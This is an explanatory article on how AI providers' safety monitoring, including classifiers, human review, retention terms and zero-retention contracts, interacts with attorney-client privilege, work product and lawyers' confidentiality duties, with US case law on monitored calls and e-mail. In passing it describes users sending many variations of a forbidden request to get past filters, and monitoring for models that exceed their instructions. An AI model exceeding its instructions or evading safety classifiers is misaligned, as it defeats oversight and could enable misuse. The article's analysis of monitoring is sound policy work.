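# Safety monitoring of AI conversations, legal privilege and professional confidentiality

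## Privilege, work product and the duty of confidentiality

Companies that run AI chatbots check users' messages and the models' answers for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. This safety monitoring, also called abuse monitoring, relies on classifiers, which are programs that score a conversation for signs of a given kind of misuse. A high score flags the conversation, which can lead to blocking, longer storage or human review, in which the provider's staff or contractors read the text. Lawyers, doctors, therapists and tax advisers use the same chatbots in their work, and they owe their clients confidentiality. Monitoring is a problem for them because some legal protections for confidential information end once its holder shares it with an outsider.

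United States law protects a client's dealings with a lawyer in three ways. Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that stops courts and opponents from demanding confidential communications between client and lawyer about legal advice. Work-product protection shields material prepared for litigation from the opposing side. The duty of confidentiality requires the lawyer to keep client information secret, and lawyer disciplinary bodies enforce it. A document can fall under all three protections or only one, and an act that ends one protection may leave the others in place.

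### Attorney-client privilege and its waiver

In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) restated the usual test for attorney-client privilege while ruling on a defendant's chats with the AI model Claude. The communication must be between a client and an attorney, it must be intended to be confidential and actually kept so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. A client who describes a debt to a lawyer across a crowded lunch table has not kept the communication confidential, and a client who asks a lawyer for a stock tip is not seeking legal advice.

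Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. A party to a lawsuit cannot refuse to answer an opponent's questions on the ground that only the lawyer knows the answer. Sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged, a point Rakoff treats as settled law.

Courts read the privilege narrowly because every successful claim keeps relevant evidence out of a case. The argument for the privilege is practical. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of US lawyers, says in the preamble to its model rules of conduct that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to follow the law, when they know that what they tell the lawyer will stay private.

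The privilege belongs to the client, who can lose it by conduct, usually by disclosing the communication. Lawyers call this waiver. A client who shows the lawyer's letter to a neighbour or a banker has ordinarily waived the privilege in it, even if the recipient promises to keep quiet and has no stake in the dispute. How much carelessness amounts to disclosure is less settled. The New York City Bar Association's task force report, *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* (2026), describes the usual inquiry as whether the holder exposed the communication on purpose or without appropriate care. On that view, waiver depends on practical exposure rather than the abstract possibility of it. The task force was trying to persuade judges to be lenient with AI users, so its description is best read as one side's statement of the law.

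### The lawyer's helpers

The privilege survives disclosure to some people other than the lawyer and client, since lawyers could not otherwise employ secretaries. The leading case on who those people are is a tax case from New York. Louis Kovel, a former revenue agent with accounting skills, worked for a law firm whose client a grand jury was investigating. Kovel refused to tell the grand jury what the client had disclosed. The trial judge held that Kovel could not claim the privilege because he was not a lawyer, and sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

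The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set the judgment aside. In *United States v. Kovel*, Judge Henry Friendly (1961) noted that few lawyers could practise without clerks, telephone operators and messengers, and saw no reason to limit the privilege to communications involving menial staff. His main argument was an analogy with interpreters. If a client speaks a foreign language, the privilege should survive whether the lawyer sends the client to an interpreter, either of them brings someone along to help, or the lawyer has a linguist interview the client alone and report back. Accounting, he wrote, is a foreign language to almost all lawyers in some cases, so the privilege should also survive when an accountant helps the lawyer understand a complicated tax story.

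Friendly also limited the privilege to clients seeking the lawyer's advice, so it does not protect a client who wants the accountant's own advice or ordinary accounting work. Lawyers cannot extend it by putting experts on the payroll and letting them work "under their own steam". A client who goes first to his own accountant, and only later to a lawyer, gets no protection for the first conversation. Friendly conceded that this line might look arbitrary.

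Later courts have kept the rule but narrowed it. In *U.S. v. Ackert* (1999), a lawyer had questioned an investment banker about a transaction in order to advise a corporate client on its taxes. The Second Circuit limited *Kovel* to helpers who clarify communications between attorney and client. The banker had instead supplied information the client did not have, so the claim failed, as the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Second Circuit Rejects Privilege Claim for Conversation with Investment Banker* recounts. By 2025, most courts had dropped the translation analogy and asked whether the helper was "nearly indispensable" to the legal advice, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025). This is stricter than Friendly's test, which required only that the accountant be "highly useful".

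### Work product

Much of what a lawyer gathers for a case does not come from the client, and the privilege does not cover it. In February 1943 the tug *J. M. Taylor* sank in the Delaware River and five of its nine crew drowned. The owners hired a lawyer, Samuel Fortenbaugh, who took signed statements from the survivors and made notes of his conversations with other witnesses. When the estate of one of the dead men sued, its lawyer asked for exact copies of the written statements and a detailed account of the oral ones. Fortenbaugh and the owners refused, and the trial court held them in contempt.

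The U.S. Supreme Court settled the point for the federal courts in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). It agreed that attorney-client privilege did not cover the witness material, since witnesses are not clients, but still refused to order the lawyer to hand it over. The Court reasoned that a lawyer has to sift facts and plan strategy without the opponent looking on, and that if opponents could get the results simply by asking, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". An opponent who showed a real need, for instance because a witness had died or disappeared, might still obtain written statements. But the Court could imagine hardly any showing that would justify making a lawyer disclose recollections of what witnesses had said aloud.

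The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern non-criminal suits in federal court, later adopted most of this. Paragraph (b)(3) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* ordinarily bars a party from obtaining documents and other physical items that the other party or its representative, such as an attorney, consultant, insurer or agent, prepared or had someone prepare for a trial or because they expected litigation. A party can still obtain the material if it has a substantial need for it and cannot get its equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the "mental impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal theories" of the attorney or other representative. In *USA v. Deloitte LLP*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge David Sentelle (2010) called this protected material, known as opinion work product,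 virtually undiscoverable.

Sentelle also explained that the written rule covers documents and tangible things, while the older *Hickman* doctrine also protects a lawyer's unwritten thoughts. Most federal appeals courts ask whether someone created the material because of expected litigation, so a document that also serves a business purpose can still be protected. The Fifth Circuit requires litigation to be the primary motive.

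The drafters wrote separate work-product rules for civil and criminal procedure, as Michael Blasie notes in a history of the doctrine. In criminal cases, Rule 16(b)(2)(A) exempts papers that the defendant, the defence lawyer or their agent made while investigating or defending the case. Rakoff read it as limiting only pretrial requests for documents, which leaves papers seized under a search warrant to the judge-made doctrine.

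Waiver works differently for work product. The protection is meant to keep material from the other side, so showing it to an outsider who poses no threat does little harm. In the *Deloitte* case, Dow Chemical had given its auditor two documents about a tax dispute because the auditor would not otherwise approve Dow's accounts without qualification. The government conceded that the documents were work product but argued that Dow had waived the protection. The court disagreed. Paul Bonner reported in the *Journal of Accountancy* that the judges found the auditor was neither a potential adversary of Dow nor a conduit to one, since Dow could expect it to keep the documents confidential. In 1997 the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, had found a waiver where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave work product to a Pentagon audit agency that had the power to sue it over its bills.

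The *Deloitte* judges also said that a memo written by the auditor could contain Dow's work product if it recorded the thinking of Dow's lawyers about the coming litigation. They sent the memo back to the trial court to determine how much of it was work product.

A document can lose attorney-client privilege and keep work-product protection. Sanmina, an electronics manufacturer, claimed a $503 million tax deduction for worthless stock in a subsidiary. It gave two memos by its in-house lawyers about the deduction to DLA Piper, a law firm it had hired to value the subsidiary. DLA Piper cited the memos in a footnote to its valuation, which Sanmina sent to the tax authorities, who then demanded the memos. In *United States v. Sanmina Corp* (2020), Judge Consuelo Callahan wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, that giving the memos to DLA Piper had waived attorney-client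 privilege but not work-product protection, except for the memos' factual content. The privilege was waived even though DLA Piper was a law firm, because the trial court had found that Sanmina went to it for a valuation.

The Ninth Circuit's test for waiver, as the law firm Severson & Werson quotes it, is whether the holder disclosed the information to an adversary or "substantially increased the opportunities for potential adversaries to obtain the information". A California federal court applied the test in 2025 to a company that had shown possible buyers seven slides its in-house counsel had prepared about a pending lawsuit. McGuireWoods reports that the court rejected the opponent's waiver claim because showing the slides to bidders had not made the opponent much more likely to see them.

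### The duty of confidentiality

Privilege and work product matter when someone tries to compel disclosure, while the duty of confidentiality binds the lawyer all the time. The standard text of that duty is Rule 1.6 of the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The Model Rules are not binding on their own, but most states have adopted them in some form, as Michael Dorf explained in FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers Competing Obligations*.

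Paragraph (a) of the ABA's Model Rule 1.6 begins, "A lawyer shall not reveal information relating to the representation of a client". The exceptions are disclosures to which the client gives informed consent, disclosures implicitly authorised by the representation, and disclosures permitted by paragraph (b), such as those needed to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm or to comply with a court order. States vary the rule. For example, the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires a lawyer to disclose information to prevent a reasonably certain death, while the ABA rule only permits it.

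The phrase "information relating to the representation" is very broad. It covers what the lawyer learns from witnesses, from records or by chance, and Richardson and Snyder (2019) observe that a client's name can fall under it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*, it even includes facts that are generally known or in the public record. So a lawyer who tells friends about a client's old conviction, found in a court register, breaches the duty even though the conviction was never privileged. The comments to the North Dakota rule allow a lawyer to discuss a case as a hypothetical, but only if the listener is not reasonably likely to work out who the client is.

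Paragraph (c) requires a lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to avoid disclosing client information by accident or without authority, and to stop people from gaining access to it without permission. This is a standard of care, so a leak does not prove a breach. The comments that the North Dakota Courts publish list factors for judging whether efforts are reasonable: how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure would be without further safeguards, what those safeguards would cost, how hard they are to put in place, and how much they would interfere with the lawyer's work. A client can insist on stricter measures or agree to looser ones. A lawyer who falls short faces professional discipline, but under the ABA's text a violation should not by itself give anyone grounds to sue.

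### A flagged conversation about poison

Suppose a lawyer is defending a client charged with murder by poisoning. In a private interview, the client describes what the victim ate and drank, what was in the house, and when the symptoms began. The lawyer uploads a note of the interview to an AI service and asks which toxins would produce those symptoms, at what dose and how fast, and whether the amount the prosecution alleges could have killed the victim. The provider's classifier for poisons and other dangerous substances flags the conversation.

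Before the upload, all three protections covered the note because it recorded a confidential conversation held for legal advice, the lawyer wrote it for a trial, and everything in it related to the representation. Now a company that is neither client nor lawyer has a copy of the note and a set of questions from which a prosecutor could reconstruct the defence.

A lawyer who uploads a client's account may disclose it to an outsider by doing so, or disclosure may occur only if a reviewer opens the file. The provider might instead count as a helper of the kind Friendly had in mind. The privilege belongs to the client, who may not know about the upload, so it is also unclear whose conduct determines whether there was a waiver. For work product, the issue is whether the provider is a conduit to the prosecution, since some providers report users to the authorities without a request (proactive referral).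 Under Rule 1.6, the lawyer may have needed the client's informed consent, and it is unclear whether using a monitored service is consistent with reasonable efforts to prevent access.

The reviewer may find it hard to tell someone defending an accused poisoner from someone planning a poisoning, because both may ask much the same questions about toxins and doses. Rule 1.6 does not bind the provider's staff. If the reviewer believes a life is in danger and calls the police, what may the police and the prosecution do with the information they receive?

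## How AI providers monitor conversations and who can read them

Several programs process the lawyer's note about the poisoning before any person could read it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a private chat to a courtroom into five stages: the conversation, automated detection, review by staff, referral to the authorities, and their later use of the text. Everything up to the staff review happens inside the provider or a cloud company that hosts its models.

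The service tier largely determines what the provider keeps and who may read it. Individuals buy consumer services on standard terms, while organisations buy enterprise services on terms that usually bar the provider from training models on their data. Software makers mostly use the models through an API, which lets one program send text to another, under separate terms.

### From the prompt to the flag

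A prompt travels over an encrypted connection to the provider's servers, where the provider can access it while the model produces an answer. The New York City Bar Association's task force distinguishes this processing from storing the text in logs and from training on it later. Answering a question does not change the model. Even if the provider later trains on the chat, another user is unlikely to be able to extract a passage that occurs only once in the training data. The task force therefore expects many privilege disputes to concern the stored chat log rather than the trained model. The log is also what a provider's reviewers would read.

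Classifiers run while the model answers, and they can stop a response or divert the request. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its safeguards can block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and route them to a different model, Opus 4.8, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. A lawyer who asks which toxins cause a set of symptoms may therefore get the answer from Opus 4.8. The classifiers need readable text only while the model responds, and no person has to see it. Some API customers have zero data retention, a contract option under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. When a risk is detected in these customers' traffic, OpenAI receives a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the prompt or the response, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

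Some monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model instead of the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company checks for misaligned behaviour, such as the model exceeding its instructions, whenever outside customers have Astra use tools. If a law firm has Astra search case files, OpenAI checks that work even if nobody at the firm has typed anything suspicious.

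Other scans run later and cover many conversations at once, so the provider has to store the conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why Anthropic does this. In one kind of attack, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each variation may look like an ordinary failed request, and the pattern appears only when a program compares them. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests.

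By default, OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier outputs from its API in abuse monitoring logs, whether or not they seem suspicious. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Under one of OpenAI's restricted storage options, the company may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated safety review.

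### Human review and action against accounts

Flagging a conversation can lead to human review. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's safety notice, the company's trained staff look at the flagged conversation, the exchanges around it and the user's pattern of behaviour. If a lawyer's question about doses is flagged, the reviewer may therefore also read the client's account of the evening.

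Anthropic has published more detailed limits for business customers who previously had zero data retention and had to give it up to use the company's strongest models. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its personnel can read these customers' stored conversations. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can get controlled access to the text, and a tamper-proof log records every access. These controls reduce the number of readers and record who they were, but they do not let the customer refuse a review.

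Human reviewers may read chats with Gemini, Google's consumer assistant. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reported in *Position* that Google kept reviewed chats for three years, even if the user deleted them from the account.

After review, the provider can act against the account. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence. As a milder measure, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI flagged the defence lawyer, the model might refuse to answer the lawyer's next questions about toxicology in the middle of a case. After a review, the provider can also refer the matter to the police on its own initiative.

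Flagged text stays in storage longer than ordinary text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers individual users, sets a limit of two years for flagged prompts and outputs and seven years for the classifier's scores. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limits for business customers. A murder case with an appeal could easily last longer than two years, but a company outside the defence team might hold a copy of the interview note for much of that time. The flag can also affect training. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy promised not to train on conversations, except that the company could use those flagged for safety review to improve its detection and enforcement.

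### Storage, review and training terms compared

For most chat products, the period before permanent deletion begins when the user deletes a chat. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company permanently deletes chats within 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions for security and legal obligations and for text already separated from the account. A temporary chat does not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

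Anthropic's published defaults for its API do not quite match. *API and data retention*, which covers models released in November 2026, says the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. But Anthropic's page on organisations' data promises deletion within 30 days. A law firm that needs to know which applies would have to settle the point in its contract.

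A guide by the Illinois ARDC, the state's disciplinary body for lawyers, cites Microsoft's 2025 documentation on OpenAI models in the Azure cloud. The table combines these terms, and its entries for Google and Microsoft date from 2025.

| Service | Default storage | Storage after a flag | Human review | Training use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer and business | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or law requires | Trained staff, after a flag | Consumers choose in settings; off by default for businesses | OpenAI, OpenAI, Cheon and colleagues |
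| OpenAI API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm or comply with law | Possible, unless the customer has an exemption | Only if the customer opts in | OpenAI |
| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Text 2 years, scores 7 years | Staff, after a flag | User setting | Anthropic, Cheon and colleagues |
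| Claude API | None, or up to 30 days; 30 days for the strongest models | Text 2 years, scores 7 years | For the strongest models, approved reviewers after a flag | Only with permission | Anthropic, Anthropic, Anthropic |
| Gemini, consumer | 18 months | 3 years | Reviewers may read chats | On by default for free users | Mireshghallah and Li |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Abuse logs, often for 30 days | In the same logs | Moderators may read logs | Off by default in business-grade tools | Illinois ARDC, Illinois ARDC |

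Claude's chat products for organisations keep conversations until someone deletes them, as the consumer version does, but Anthropic does not train on those conversations without permission.

Users can also extend storage by accident. If someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years. Mireshghallah and Li found that OpenAI could train on the entire conversation after such a click, even if the user had opted out of training. An associate who gives a good draft a thumbs-up may not know the click has these effects.

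Researchers have complained about how little such terms disclose. According to Cheon and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by King and colleagues found that leading developers' privacy policies often omitted key information about how companies trained on conversations and how long they kept them. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had published retention periods for most of their products. Lawyers still cannot look up how alarming a question has to be before a classifier flags it. Companies have a reason to keep that threshold secret, since people planning harm would use it to avoid being flagged. Cheon and colleagues partly accept this and ask companies to publish the facts that lead to a police referral, such as a target or a weapon, but not the detection algorithm.

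### Zero data retention and modified abuse monitoring

Lawyers noticed early that a provider could still read prompts sent to a service that seemed closed. In 2024 JD Supra relayed a warning about a loophole in a Microsoft service that allowed Microsoft to review users' prompts in certain circumstances under its abuse-monitoring policy. Zero data retention and modified abuse monitoring are the two main contract options for closing such loopholes.

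OpenAI and Microsoft both offer an exemption from content logging called modified abuse monitoring. An OpenAI API customer needs the company's prior approval and must accept additional requirements. OpenAI then leaves the customer's prompts and responses out of its abuse logs, apart from some images and files. The customer can still use features that store data for other purposes. For instance, one of OpenAI's main interfaces stores responses for at least 30 days by default so that a program can retrieve them later. A firm with only this exemption could therefore still leave a copy of its conversations on OpenAI's servers.

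Zero data retention also turns off that default storage, but it does not cover every feature. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, batches of requests and saved conversations for weeks or until the customer deletes them, because those features cannot work without storage. Anthropic also excludes some features from zero retention, but does not block customers from using them. If a developer at a firm with zero retention uses the Claude file-storage feature, the arrangement does not cover that file, and the developer sees no error message.

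Zero retention is available only to some customers and for some products. Anthropic's sales team grants it separately to each organisation, so a firm with two corporate accounts needs it on both. It covers the API and some uses of the programming tool Claude Code, but not ordinary chats on Claude's team and enterprise plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's option has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. A sole practitioner with a paid consumer subscription therefore does not get zero retention from either company.

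Live classifiers still run under zero retention. OpenAI also scans the images and files customers submit for child sexual abuse material. If the scan finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the contract, because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material. This exception could affect innocent professional work, such as a doctor's photograph of a child's injury that a lawyer uploads in a custody case.

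Anthropic's exception is much wider. If its automated safety systems flag a chat, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years despite a zero-retention agreement. The lawyer's questions about poison might trigger this exception. Under OpenAI's standard zero-retention terms, staff cannot review the text of prompts and responses, so the same questions would give the company only a signal. Two firms could therefore both truthfully tell a client that their provider keeps nothing after answering, subject to exceptions, even if only one of the providers had stored the client's story.

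"Zero retention" has a third meaning in the Illinois guide, which distinguishes storage by the model from storage for abuse monitoring. The guide warns lawyers that a provider may keep abuse-monitoring logs, often for 30 days, even when the model itself retains nothing. Some providers will also turn off those logs for approved accounts. A court order to preserve data for a lawsuit can override normal deletion, but only for logs that exist.

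### Terms for the strongest models of 2026

For about two years, firms could assume that zero retention applied to their whole account. In June 2026, Anthropic began setting retention by model. Business customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of retention, even if they already had a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic argues in *Covered Models*, its list of the models under this rule, that their abilities in areas such as hacking make misuse riskier, and that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. The list also includes the November releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

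A firm could switch on 30-day storage in one workspace, use Fable there, and keep its other workspaces and older models on zero retention. That only helps if lawyers know which matters belong in which workspace.

OpenAI publicly took the opposite position, saying on August 19 that it would continue to offer zero retention for its most advanced models. It said a new system would look for patterns of misuse across related interactions without showing the content to staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's data log requirement. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI offered it with zero retention to approved API customers.

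The contrast has since become less sharp. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* responded to complaints from banks, hospitals, law firms and others by announcing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and review flags themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these customers work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material. It planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw this temporary arrangement, and live classifiers still apply to all traffic.

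OpenAI's contract terms let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice in advance, and provide two replacements. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it. So a law firm could begin 2027 with zero retention on both companies' leading models, but neither company has promised to keep those terms.

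### Access through a legal software vendor

Many lawyers use a research or drafting tool from a legal software vendor, which sends their text to a model through an API. These lawyers have no contract with the company that built the model. The vendor controls the retention setting, as the Illinois ARDC points out. The law firm can ask about the setting but cannot change it.

At least two companies may then monitor the same conversation. The model provider's classifiers run on the text as it arrives. The vendor may also have to monitor its users, because OpenAI makes customers with zero retention or modified abuse monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. An exemption that keeps OpenAI's staff from reading client material may therefore give the vendor's staff a reason to read it. Anthropic's new safeguards could have the same effect, because they send flags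 to the customer. If the customer is the software vendor, the flags are opened by the vendor's staff, not the law firm's.

Vendors also need special terms to offer zero retention on the strongest Claude models. The temporary zero-retention option covers a customer's internal applications, but a vendor's product is external. Anthropic says that certain products built on Claude may extend the option to their own eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. If a law firm uses Fable through a vendor, zero retention may therefore depend on the vendor's agreement with Anthropic.

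If the vendor reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud, the cloud company handles the data, and the 30-day storage for the strongest models takes place in its environment. For GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, Amazon keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days and processes it automatically, according to HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, which reproduces Amazon's announcement. Customers can also ask Amazon for zero retention. A firm that wants to know who can read its client's note therefore needs to check the vendor, the cloud host and the model provider, since their settings may differ.

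### How often classifiers are wrong

A classifier can fail by missing real misuse or by flagging a harmless conversation. Lawyers mainly have reason to worry about the second error, since it can expose a client's account to a reader who had no reason to see it. Forrester reports that, according to Anthropic, the safeguards on Fable 5 divert a request to another model in under 5 percent of sessions. That figure is an upper limit on how often the safeguards trigger, and it includes both correct decisions and mistakes. It also covers only diversion while the model answers, so it does not show how many conversations Anthropic stores for longer or how many its staff read. Providers also largely keep to themselves how often they refer users to the police and how often they are wrong, according to 2026 work by Christakis that Cheon and colleagues cite.

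Even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false flags if misuse is rare. In an invented example, 100 out of a million conversations involve real misuse, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everything else. It flags 90 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flags are correct. Providers use human reviewers partly to sort these out. Anthropic says human review is valuable because it confirms real misuse and clears false positives, but in this example reviewers would spend most of their time reading conversations that should not have been flagged.

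AI providers probably flag legal work about crime and security more often than other legal work. Defence lawyers must describe crimes in detail, and a lawyer advising a hacked company may paste in the attacker's code or ransom note. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 cover hacking, biology and chemistry, which come up far more in this work than in a lease or a will. Saying that the purpose is legitimate may not help much, because providers also look for people who disguise a threat as routine research.

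The newer scans may also flag ordinary legal work. A lawyer who asks about the same toxin thirty times with slightly different doses, to test an expert's testimony, resembles a user trying variations of a forbidden request. Three members of a defence team asking similar questions from separate accounts could resemble a group coordinating across accounts. This is an inference from what the scans are designed to detect, not a measured result, and a classifier trained on enough legal work might learn the difference.

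### Estimating how many privileged conversations staff read

A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

privileged conversations read by staff = number of conversations × share that is privileged × share of those flagged × share of flags reviewed

Suppose a provider handles 1 billion conversations a month, and 0.1 percent of them, or 1 million, would be privileged if the law treated the provider as an intermediary whose involvement does not defeat privilege. If classifiers flag 0.5 percent of those 1 million and staff review one flag in ten, staff read 500 of these conversations a month. All four inputs are assumptions, and the result is proportional to each. Staff would read 5,000 at a flag rate of 5 percent and 50 at a rate of 0.05 percent.

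The flag rate in the formula has to be the rate for privileged conversations, which may differ from the rate for all traffic. Suppose a tenth of the privileged conversations concern crime or security, and classifiers flag 5 percent of those and 0.5 percent of the rest. Classifiers would then flag 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations about crime or security and 4,500 of the other 900,000. Staff would read 950 conversations instead of 500, and more than half of those would be about crime or security, where a client is most likely to face prison.

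A lawyer's risk accumulates over a case. With a 5 percent flag rate and one flag in ten reviewed, each conversation has a 0.5 percent chance of being read by staff. For a defence lawyer who has 200 such conversations, the chance that staff will read at least one is about 63 percent, since 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. At the lower flag rate of 0.5 percent, it is just under 10 percent. These figures hold only if the conversations are independent. Flags would probably cluster, because questions in one case resemble each other. At the same average rate, staff would then read conversations from fewer lawyers, but more from each of those lawyers.

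Contract terms can bring the last factor in the formula close to zero. Under OpenAI's standard zero-retention terms, staff review only images that the scan for child abuse material has flagged. Anthropic's new safeguards let a customer choose fully automated review, but the customer must select this separately from storage in its own cloud. The classifiers would still process all 1 million privileged conversations.

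## What courts decided about monitored phones, workplace e-mail and webmail

Clients contacted lawyers over monitored channels long before chatbots existed. Prisons record inmates' calls, employers inspect staff e-mail, and webmail companies scan attachments for illegal images. Court decisions about these channels are the closest precedents for conversations with a monitored AI service. The decisions depend mainly on whether the speaker knew about the monitoring, whether anyone actually listened to or read the communication, and who had a right to do so.

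### Recorded calls from jail

Joel Rodriguez was in a federal jail on drug charges when he telephoned his sister Francia in March 2009. He wanted their brother to tell his lawyer that he wanted to "cop out", or plead guilty, before his indictment, because another inmate had told him that an early plea meant a shorter sentence. The jail recorded the call. At trial, prosecutors used it as evidence that he believed he was guilty, and he was sentenced to eight years.

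Rodriguez argued on appeal that privilege covered a message meant for his lawyer, but the Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Rodriguez* (2011). Lawyers usually cite the decision as *United States v. Mejia*, after his co-defendant, and Rakoff relied on it in *Heppner*. Judge Rosemary Pooler accepted that prisoners keep the privilege and that advising on a plea is central to a defence lawyer's work. But Rodriguez did not dispute that he knew the call was being recorded. Pooler treated the recording as an "unsympathetic third party" and held that he had not kept the message confidential because he spoke anyway. Her reasoning did not depend on whether a guard had listened to the call.

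Other appeals courts had reached similar results. In 2003 the Eighth Circuit denied the privilege even for calls between inmates and their lawyers, because both sides knew the calls were recorded. In 1998 the Seventh Circuit took the same view of the privilege for conversations between spouses.

Rodriguez objected that this rule would discourage prisoners from resolving their cases by plea. Pooler replied that Rodriguez had other ways to reach his lawyer. Federal rules forbid prison staff to monitor an inmate's properly placed call to an attorney, or to read or copy marked legal mail. Rodriguez could also have told his sister that he had an important message for the lawyer without revealing its contents. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the nearest equivalent to an unmonitored call to a lawyer is zero data retention. A lawyer whose firm has zero data retention but who uses a personal consumer account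 is in a position rather like Rodriguez's.

The exemption for lawyers' calls can also fail, as Prison Legal News reported in *New York City Jails Admit Illegally Recording Over 2,200 Attorney-Client Phone Calls*. Inmates who trusted the exemption did not know that the jail was recording them, so the reasoning in *Mejia* would not defeat their claims. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn have also tried to extend *Mejia* to e-mail, citing the recorded call as analogous in a letter about inmates' e-mail to their lawyers (U.S. Attorney's Office, EDNY, 2014).

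### Private legal advice on an employer's system

Inmates have little choice of telephone, but employees can usually write to a personal lawyer from home. The leading test for employees who write from work comes from a telecommunications company's bankruptcy. Five of the company's senior officers had used its e-mail system to consult their own lawyer, apparently about disputes with the company. The trustee who took over the company found the messages on its servers and asked for permission to use them.

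Judge Stuart Bernstein of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court, S.D.N.Y., in *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005), found no earlier decision on whether such messages were privileged. He therefore borrowed four questions from cases about employees' privacy at work:

- Does the company ban personal or other objectionable use?
- Does the company monitor the employee's computer or e-mail?
- Do third parties have a right of access to the computer or e-mails?
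- Did the company notify the employee of its use and monitoring policies, or did the employee know about them anyway?

Bernstein easily found that the company had access to the officers' e-mail. It could read anything on its own servers, so he compared sending a message to putting a copy in the company's files. But access alone did not end the privilege, and the evidence on the other questions conflicted. The trustee produced written policies stating that e-mail was company property and not private. The officers denied that the policies applied to their company, although its general counsel had earlier written a memo implying that they did. Because the evidence conflicted, Bernstein refused to rule that the officers had lost the privilege. He did find that they had waived it for some messages they sent to the company's own bankruptcy lawyer and a company consultant.

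Two later cases show how much a warning can matter. Marina Stengart, a nursing director at a home-care company, wrote to her lawyer in December 2007 from a company laptop, using her password-protected Yahoo account. The browser saved copies of the pages without her knowledge. After she left and sued for discrimination, the company's experts recovered seven or eight of the messages. The company's policy reserved the right to review everything on its "media systems and services", but it permitted occasional personal use and did not mention personal webmail.

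In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee's Yahoo e-mails with her lawyer were still privileged. She had taken precautions, and the company's policy gave her no reason to expect that it would read them. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner added that even a clear warning that the company could read such messages would be unenforceable. He reasoned that an employer can discipline someone for spending the working day on private legal business without reading what the employee told the lawyer.

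Gina Holmes, an executive assistant in California, lost on different facts. She e-mailed a lawyer from her employer's computer about suing the company. She had read and signed a handbook that banned personal e-mail, allowed the company to inspect any message at any time, and compared e-mail to a postcard. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co.* (2011), the California Court of Appeal likened her messages to consulting a lawyer loudly in the employer's conference room with the door open. Holmes argued that the company did not in practice monitor e-mail, but according to Inside Privacy's *No More Secrets*, the court held that this did not matter unless the company had explicitly contradicted its warning.

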